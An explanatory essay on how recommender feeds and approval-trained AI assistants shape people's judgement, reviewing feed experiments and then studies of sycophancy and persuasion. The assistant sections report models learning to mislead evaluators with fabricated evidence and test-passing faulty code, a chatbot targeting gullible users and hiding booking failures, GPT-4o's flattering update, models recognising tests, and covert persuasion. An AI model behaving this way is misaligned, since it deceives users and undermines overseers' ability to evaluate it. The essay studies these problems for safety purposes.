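People sometimes click with the feed's next recommendation in mind. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She decides deliberately whether to play a recommendation, but impulse determines how long she keeps listening. The platform aims to keep her listening for as long as possible, so it favors the singer's songs.

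Suppose calm music is worth 1 to her and the singer 0.75. If enough other users favour the singer, the platform will recommend the singer by default. She can accept and get 0.75 each time, or refuse once, get nothing, and then receive calm music worth 1 each time. If γ is how much she values the next recommendation relative to the current one, refusing pays when

γ × 1 > 0.75

Shirali measures foresight by an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ). By this measure, the user has to look more than four recommendations ahead to turn down the singer. If she is less patient, she will accept the singer and the platform will get its preferred outcome, even though she is the leader in this game.

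A button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. If the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button carries a penalty of 0.125, the required horizon falls from four recommendations to three. Shirali proves these results for a model in which people know what they want and their interests stay fixed during a session. The results therefore establish when someone can steer a feed, but not whether the feed will change that person.

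One person may have little influence over a platform that optimizes only for total clicks. In a simulation in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), one user clicked less as recommendations pulled them away from their original opinion, but the other 99 clicked on everything, so the overall click rate hardly changed. Users may do better by acting for one another. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models people who deliberately distort their ratings to improve others' recommendations, and finds that nobody ends up worse off under the model's assumptions.

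Strategic clicks also make Carroll and colleagues' method less reliable, because its choice model assumes that people choose what they like at that moment. If the woman refuses the singer at work, the network may infer that she dislikes the singer, even though she would gladly listen that evening. The estimate of her initial preferences would then be wrong, and the penalty would keep the feed close to a taste she never had.

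## What experiments on real users of feeds have found

The simulated readers in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment became more partisan because the programmers wrote a rule that made them do so. With real people, researchers have to test whether any change happens at all. Most experiments measure only part of the loop, such as the posts a feed shows, the posts people click, or the opinions they report afterwards, and a change in one of these does not necessarily lead to a change in the next.

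### Taking the viewer out of the loop

When someone's YouTube history fills up with far-right videos, the recommender may have suggested them or the person may have searched them out. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) separated the two using bots, programs that log in and watch videos as a person would. The study used the viewing histories of 125 people, each 120 videos long, from a panel whose desktop browsing Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the person's remaining 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations, one choosing the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the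 home page.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bots that copied people. The baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for the home page, on a scale where one standard deviation across videos is 0.08. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the number of far-right videos in the viewing history. In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, though a few still appeared on the home page after 90.

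In early 2023, when the bots ran, YouTube's recommendations were milder than the videos heavy partisan viewers were choosing. YouTube had made large changes to its algorithm in 2019, and nobody outside the company can rerun the old version to check the earlier accusations about it.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the two kinds of bot "user preference", but their comparison can't establish that. The real viewers were seeing recommendations while they built up those histories, and probably for years before. If a recommender had given someone a taste for far-right videos in 2018, the copying bot would reproduce that taste and the researchers would attribute it to the viewer. Bots have no tastes that could change, so they are good for measuring what a recommender offers but can't measure how it affects people.

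### Half an hour of one-sided recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, measured attitudes in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), describes the design used with the first 7,851. Participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later they visited a site that looked like YouTube, where they watched up to five videos, choosing each one after the first from four recommendations. For some people, most of the recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. Others got an equal mix of both sides. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

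The recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but barely changed their opinions on the policy or their feelings about the other party. This is evidence against the idea that one session of slanted videos is enough to change someone's politics. Liu and colleagues say it does not rule out effects from long exposure, or on a small number of susceptible people.

### Reordering people's own feeds

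During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta changed the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In one experiment, published in 2023, they replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed (newest posts first) for up to three months. As Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) summarise in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, people saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In a related experiment, researchers changed how much people saw from like-minded sources and also found no effect on attitudes.

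Three months is long enough that these results are hard to dismiss. But a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. For example, it can remove an angry post that the algorithm would have promoted and show a different angry post because it is recent.

A narrower change had a measurable effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, studied 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. The paper's first version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic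 practices. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts down for some people and adding them for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). About three-quarters of them said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

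One group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than its controls and the other saw only 23% more, yet the effects were about equal in size. Adding hostile posts may therefore do more harm than removing the same number does good. The confidence intervals are too wide to conclude this, but it is worth testing.

Piccardi and colleagues say that a change of this size matches about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between Americans of different parties. That comparison doesn't show that the effect lasts. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, and by then the effects on anger and sadness, which were clear when people answered questions while scrolling, were no longer significant.

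Time on the site, reposts and likes did not change significantly in either group. But small losses would have been hard to detect with 1,256 people, and they might still matter to a platform with hundreds of millions of users. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes a browser-extension study that links toxic content to higher engagement.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

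The Meta experiment took the algorithm away from people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues tested both removing and adding the algorithm on X, which in 2023 let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Among the people they recruited, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers, who worked without X's involvement, randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who finished.

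The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers in the political rows mean a more conservative position or, on Ukraine, a more pro-Kremlin one.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Seeing the investigations of Trump as unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
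| All policy and news attitudes together | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on were statistically significant except the last, while none of the effects of switching it off were. 33% of the people who stayed on the chronological feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 41% of those who moved to the algorithmic feed.

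Switching on and switching off had different effects, although one significant result and one non-significant result would not be enough to show this. If switching off had fully reversed the effect of switching on, overall attitudes would have moved by about −0.12. The estimate was +0.02, and its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which is far from −0.12.

#### Do the accounts people follow explain the difference?

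Gauthier and colleagues think that people who switch the algorithm on find new accounts, follow them, and keep seeing their posts after switching it off. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists (27% of the feed, up from 21%) and far fewer from news organisations (11%, down from 27%). People who switched it on began following more conservative accounts, by 0.17 standard deviations, especially those of conservative activists. People who switched it off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

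The researchers then compared what people would see on a chronological feed at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had never left the chronological feed. Users had chosen which accounts to follow partly from what the algorithm showed them, and they still follow those accounts after turning it off. A chronological feed is therefore not what someone would have seen if the algorithm had never existed.

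This explains at least part of the difference, and it would also help explain why the Meta experiment found no effect. It fits a 2018 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook altogether became less polarised, since they lost the accounts as well as the ranking.

But the evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the asymmetry. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed, and they did not randomise which accounts people followed. Opinions can also persist for reasons unrelated to a feed. And people who had chosen the chronological setting may react differently to an algorithm from people who had accepted the default. Reweighting the two groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but it can't correct for a difference such as a wish for control. A stronger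 test would switch the algorithm on for randomly chosen newcomers, switch it off again, and reset the list of followed accounts for half of them.

The results also don't show whether anyone's preferences changed. Someone who read more criticism of Ukraine's president may have formed a new belief about him while still wanting the same things from a government. The change in policy priorities comes closer to a change in what people want, but people could also rank inflation higher because they learned it was worse than they had thought.

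### What people click and what they say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether ranking by engagement gives people roughly the posts they say they want. The study involved 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets from each person's algorithmic feed and the ten newest from the accounts that person followed. Each person then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed they came from. The study took a snapshot of each feed and did not change what anyone saw on Twitter.

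The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). Milli and colleagues also asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. People slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection (by 0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so engagement and stated preference conflicted on political tweets but roughly agreed on everything else.

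Milli and colleagues then reranked the same tweets by people's answers to a question about each one. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Many people apparently want to see their opponents insulted, or at least don't mind it. They might not endorse that wish on reflection, but they can answer a question about a tweet without reflecting. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which was their own choice and not the users', hostility towards the other side also fell sharply, and people didn't get more tweets from their own side.

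Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied values such as tolerance and dominance in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and collected their feeds. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), posts from accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, while posts the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to conflict with them.

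The likely cause is that replies are a poor signal of what people want to see. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to things that made them angry. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm seems to have weighted them heavily, so arguing with a post brought more like it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the finding when it describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since the conflict with people's values showed up in replies.

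Epstein's study was observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused the mismatch. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave that explanation some support when he confirmed that angry replies had been bringing people more posts of the same kind. Bier said that in July 2026 X began giving much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. If that is right, X fixed much of the problem by changing how it interpreted users' behaviour, without waiting for users to change it.

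Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform just as much.

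### How people try to train their feeds

People also influence feeds, sometimes deliberately. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues asked 750 people to listen to songs on a music player in two short sessions. The player chose every song at random, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what people believed about the player. Half expected personal recommendations at the end. The other half heard only that their behaviour would help the researchers learn about musical tastes. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new.

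People who thought ratings mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than those who did not, skipped three more songs within five seconds, and listened to each song for roughly 18% less time. They seem to have given up some immediate enjoyment to teach the player what they liked.

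The second comparison is the better evidence of steering. If people used the ratings only to improve their own recommendations, telling them that ratings mattered should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, so some participants may have been trying to help the algorithm learn. Still, nearly half the participants reported steering their feeds in everyday life. Some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of it, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

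The experiment shows that people try to steer the algorithm, but it can't show whether they succeed, because nothing they did changed the songs. It also suggests that two people with identical tastes can leave different behavioral data because they have different beliefs about how the algorithm works.

A more direct control would save people from having to show their preferences through clicks. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that lets people set how much weight their feed gives to each of 19 values, and tested it in two experiments with 141 and 250 people. According to the project page, people recognised the resulting feed 76.1% of the time when it followed one value and 63.4% when it combined several. People can therefore set a trade-off that the feed follows, but it is harder for them to tell whether the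 feed is following their settings when they combine several values.

Earlier feeds may still have shaped the values people state. Epstein also warns that a feed built entirely around a person's values could become an echo chamber, and suspects that many people would want to see a range of views if asked.

### Why weeks of evidence don't settle what happens over years

A small effect after one week can add up to very different totals, depending on how quickly it fades. Suppose a feed cools someone's feelings towards the other party by 2 degrees each week, and part of the accumulated change fades before the next week. If half of it fades, the total levels off at 4 degrees. If only 5% fades, the total reaches 37 degrees after a year. That figure is implausibly large, so either more than 5% must fade or people must respond less as they get used to the posts. But a one-week experiment with a survey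 the next day would give the same result at either rate.

Short experiments can also miss effects worth knowing about. Judging by the confidence interval for overall attitudes, the study of X had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of 0.12 standard deviations from switching on the algorithmic feed, but only about a one-in-five chance of detecting one of 0.05. An effect of 0.05 might hardly matter by itself, but it could matter a great deal if that much were added every couple of months.

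Longer experiments on individuals would still not measure how an algorithm changes what people write. Milli and colleagues point out that people may learn to write what the algorithm rewards, and that those posts then reach everyone, including people with chronological feeds. Suppose 10% of posts were hostile before a platform introduced its algorithm. Writers adapt until 20% are hostile, and the algorithm promotes those posts until they fill 25% of the feed. An experiment that gives some people a chronological feed will compare 25% with 20% and find an effect of 5 percentage points, although the algorithm's full effect is 15 points.

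It would be just as wrong to assume that feeds caused a long-term trend. Hostility between supporters of the two main American parties had been growing for decades before Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016. Cable news and changes in the parties are plausible causes, and feeds may partly reflect existing hostility. Removing one source may also change little if people can find the same material elsewhere. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research that found that after the closure of Parler, a social network popular with the American right, its users went on consuming about as much conspiracy content on other sites.

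A platform could measure slow effects on users by randomly assigning people to different feeds when they join, before they have followed anyone, and surveying them for several years. To measure effects on creators, it would have to change the feeds of whole communities whose members mostly read one another, and compare what those members write. Researchers can't run the second experiment with a browser extension, because creators write for the feed that most of their audience sees.

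## Assistants trained on people's approval

The engineers behind a feed have to guess what an angry reply means, whereas the developers of an AI assistant can ask people which of two answers is better. This avoids some misreadings, but the developers may then build any weakness in people's judgement into the assistant's training.

### The training loop

1. People judge the assistant's answers. Paid raters usually compare two at a time, while ordinary users may just press thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
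2. The developers fit the reward model to these judgements. It gives each answer a score r and usually assumes that people's choices between answers A and B depend only on the difference between the two scores: chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).
3. They train the assistant to score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.
4. The company releases the new version. People use it, and some of them supply ratings for the next round.

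Human judgement can change at two points in this loop. Within a conversation, people read an answer before they rate it, so the answer can change their minds about what they are judging. Between rounds of training, months of using the assistant can change what people expect of the next answer.

The assistant can also come to exploit people's judgement without changing it. Suppose raters compare two answers that are equally good, except that one agrees with the user, and 60% of raters choose that one. The reward model will score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A common training objective is the average score minus β times a measure of how far the assistant has moved from its starting point (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The assistant that does best on this objective has

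odds of agreeing = starting odds × 1.5^(1/β)

If raters are split 60–40 in favor of agreement throughout, an assistant that agreed half the time at the start ends up agreeing 60% of the time when β is 1, 84% when β is 0.25 and 98% when β is 0.1.

Real raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers from three large collections of human ratings by how far each agreed with the user. When one answer agreed more than the other, raters preferred it about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third.

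Much of that agreement was justified because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement when the situation calls for correction or resistance. In Chatbot Arena, which gathers votes from people comparing answers on an open website, the more agreeable answer to users' unsound moral or interpersonal claims won more often than it lost, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which sampled raters across five countries to study differences in values, the more agreeable answer to such claims lost slightly more often than it won.

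Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that raters teach assistants to flatter. The results do weaken it as a description of raters, but a small average preference for agreement can still have a large effect after training, depending on whether the reward model learns when agreement is warranted or only that raters tend to prefer it.

### Answers that convince without being right

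In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes answers better or only more convincing. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program.

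The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and one with a reward model built for the task. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed people's judgements a good deal.

| Task | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
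| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

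The programming result should be interpreted carefully because the model was trained without human ratings. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot study that people checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This was a reasonable imitation of human checking, and it shows how a model can learn to pass people's usual checks without achieving what the checks are for. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's answers improved and misled people far less often.

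The training in Wen and colleagues' study made answers harder to judge without reducing the evaluators' skill, although the paper describes it as weakening people's ability to evaluate. The same people judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, and they spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. An overseer whose error rate rises may therefore need more time or better tools, and retraining the overseer might not help.

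### Finding the users who will approve

Unlike most paid raters, a user may have told the assistant a great deal about themselves, which gives training another way to raise approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

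In one setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, to a therapy chatbot. The researchers arranged for only 2% of the users to reward the chatbot for encouraging them. After training, the chatbot encouraged those users and gave the rest proper advice. The users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible, but the chatbot still learned to target those users when the researchers removed these hints and left other differences in place.

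The chatbot got its reward by treating different users differently, without having to change their minds. In another setting, it did influence the user's decision. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the simulation gave those who tried it a pleasant experience, which raised their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, but it shows how training could favour an answer because of what the user does next.

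Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed the targeted behaviour because their questions did not contain the cues that triggered it. Reading real conversations would work better. If 2% of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 100 at random has an 87% chance of seeing at least one harmful conversation, though they would still have to recognise it.

Filtering the training data had mixed results. One chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through, because they could not see the error message. When a second model removed such conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped making false claims and started talking users out of booking. The ratings still rewarded anything that kept users from learning of the failure, and the filter had blocked only the most obvious way to hide it.

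The experiment shows that an assistant can learn to give harmful advice even when few users reward it. It can't show how many real users would do so, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real case followed within months, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

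OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers combine many reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, including how the model used memory, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

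Before the release, OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. OpenAI had therefore used people's approval both to train the model and to test it. A model that had become better at pleasing people would do well in both training and testing, whether or not its advice had improved.

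### What newer models show

The models in the 2024 experiments were small even for their time, and developers have since worked on sycophancy directly. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's testing, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight rise in "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising. An assistant that objects to everything would score well on a test for flattery but would be no more useful than a flatterer to someone trying to find out whether they are right.

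The system card also reports that Sonnet 5 recognises tests much more often than earlier models did. Anthropic has found only modest effects on its behaviour so far, but test results are harder to trust if a model can recognise tests. Scores may also depend on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) finds differences in sycophancy between a company's app and its programming interface (API), so a benchmark run through one may not reflect what users of the other get.

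Personal information can still make newer assistants too agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to tempt them into sycophancy. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long stretch of neutral text lowered it slightly. The models' parameters did not change, so an assistant can become more sycophantic as it learns about a user, without further training on approval.

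Developers now also use language models as judges, in place of some human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges told to emphasise values such as empathy and social harmony, and compared it with models whose judges played those values down. The emphasis raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect; when values were chosen at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. A company could therefore replace its human raters and still get some sycophancy from the wording of the judge's instructions.

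### People behave differently when they are teaching

The reward model treats people's choices as evidence of what they prefer. But people who know that a machine is learning from them may make choices to teach it, as some listeners did with the music player they thought was learning their tastes.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train AI. Participants changed how they played to teach the AI the behaviour they wanted from it. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants. In earlier work by the same group, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness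 into AI*, people gave up money to teach an AI to be fair.

Someone who refuses a poor offer in order to teach a machine fairness is showing what they want it to do, which may differ from what they would do for themselves. A developer might prefer that kind of evidence, but it will be misleading if the developer wants to predict how people ordinarily behave.

Treiman and colleagues also found that people who had trained an AI kept playing in the new way afterwards, and concluded that it had become a habit. This is good evidence of a lasting change in behaviour but weaker evidence of a change in what people want, because someone can keep refusing low offers out of habit without caring more about fairness than before.

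Developers can also change raters deliberately. In 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the formula that a reward-learning algorithm assumes. They showed people the quantities in the formula, trained them to follow it, or reworded the question, and each approach had some effect. They wanted to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. If this works, the reward model will be more accurate. But the person has adapted to the machine, so a closer fit between the ratings and the formula is no longer independent evidence that the formula describes how people judge.

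### Small biases that grow

A reward model imitates human judgement, so it can also pick up human bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people to a machine and back to other people. Fifty people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and decided whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

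The program had exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers replaced those answers with random ones, 53% of which were "more sad", the program chose "more sad" every time. If the faces give no clue to the answer, a program trained to be right as often as possible will always pick the more common answer. The reward model in the earlier example could turn a 60–40 split into near-unanimity for much the same reason.

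New participants then judged groups of faces, saw the biased program's answer to each and could change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the program's, were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. People who saw answers from other humans instead did not become more biased. When the program's answers were labeled as coming from a human, the figure rose only to 55%, so people were responding both to the answers and to the belief that they came from an AI.

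In a second experiment, people estimated what share of a crowd of dots was moving to the right. A program that overestimated the share made people's estimates more biased, and an accurate program made them more accurate. The two effects were equally large, but people thought the accurate program had influenced them more. An overseer's sense of having been influenced may therefore be a poor warning of bias.

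Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they followed it for only one cycle and did not train a new program on the judgements of the people whom the first had biased. Those people also never learned the right answers, so it was sensible for them to learn from a consistent program. Raters who regularly find out whether they were right would probably drift less, but nobody can give them that feedback on questions of taste or values.

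### When people like advice that misleads them

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how an assistant's answers changed people's judgement and how much people approved of the answers. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic assistant, which was about as affirming as commercial ones at the time, or one the researchers had made less sycophantic.

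After eight rounds of conversation, people who used the sycophantic assistant were about one point surer on a seven-point scale that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If developers trained on those ratings, they would reward the version that made people surer of themselves. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it can't show whether sycophantic advice left people worse off than no advice would have.

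Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did include such a group in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an assistant before deciding. The assistant gave 63% more arguments for whatever they were leaning towards than against it. Yet the conversations brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. People also became more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the assistant would push people further apart.

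A more sycophantic version of the assistant brought people's views together less, but it did not drive them apart compared with having no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. In support of this, the views of people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those of people who used it less often.

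Cheng and colleagues compared an ordinary level of flattery with less of it, and participants rated the more sycophantic assistant higher. In a later study, Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary level with more, and participants found the extra-sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable. Both results make sense if approval peaks somewhere near the level that assistants already have. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

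So training on approval may increase sycophancy only up to a point. But the amount of flattery that people like best may still impair their judgement, as the participants who became less willing to make amends suggest. An overseer can also correct for an assistant's slant only if they know roughly how large it is, and it may change with each new version.

### How far a chatbot can move opinion

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot that tries to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared that design with more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before any persuasion began. The voters' average trust in it rose slightly over those weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

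For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version of the assistant that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
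|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert version had few chances to persuade anyone. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to make it easier to bring up. When the subject did come up, the sentences mentioning it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

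Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect on people who did receive a covert argument was only 0.068 standard deviations. Timing may explain some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas people in the covert group might have read their last argument weeks before they were surveyed. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations at first, and by 0.10 when the researchers asked again three weeks later. Much of the effect of a focused conversation can last for weeks, but a survey taken straight afterwards probably overstates the lasting effect.

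These results are reassuring about the risk of a company quietly adding an argument to a general-purpose assistant, at least over eight weeks and on a topic few people bring up. They are much less reassuring about people who oversee an AI system's work, because they read the system's case for that work all day, and the subject they have to judge comes up every time. Their position is closer to that of the people in the open conversation.

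Knowing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did not protect people either. Those in the open conversation rated it far more likely to be trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn did, and their views still moved by 21 points. An overseer may have firmer views than most people have about basic income, and the training and time to check the system's claims. The experiment tested none of these advantages.

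It also left out the training loop. The chatbot followed a fixed instruction and did not learn which arguments worked. Training it on users' approval might have discouraged covert persuasion, since people who had the covert version found the assistant slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. But when Velez and colleagues used a reward model to score covert and openly persuasive replies to the same messages, the covert replies scored higher. If an assistant gained from changing people's minds, training it on approval could therefore favour doing so covertly.

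Velez and colleagues measured opinions about basic income, and someone who changes their view of it may simply have heard a good argument. A change in what an overseer accepts as a good answer would be more serious, but they did not measure that.

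## Designing oversight when the overseer is inside the loop

A company that trains an assistant on its raters' approval can detect changes in the raters' standards only if it saved a baseline before the changes began. It also has to decide which changes it would welcome. A sensible order is to decide this first, then save the baseline, limit the updates, remove the assistant's reward for influencing its raters, and keep checking whether these measures have worked.

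### Write down which judgements may change, and who may change them

Suppose the raters judge answers to questions about personal finance. The company may want them to change their minds about a tax rule after checking the law, or about tone after it revises its instructions. It probably doesn't want them to come to prefer confident answers just because they have read thousands of confident answers. If the company writes down which changes it would accept before training begins, it will find it harder to describe any later change as an improvement.

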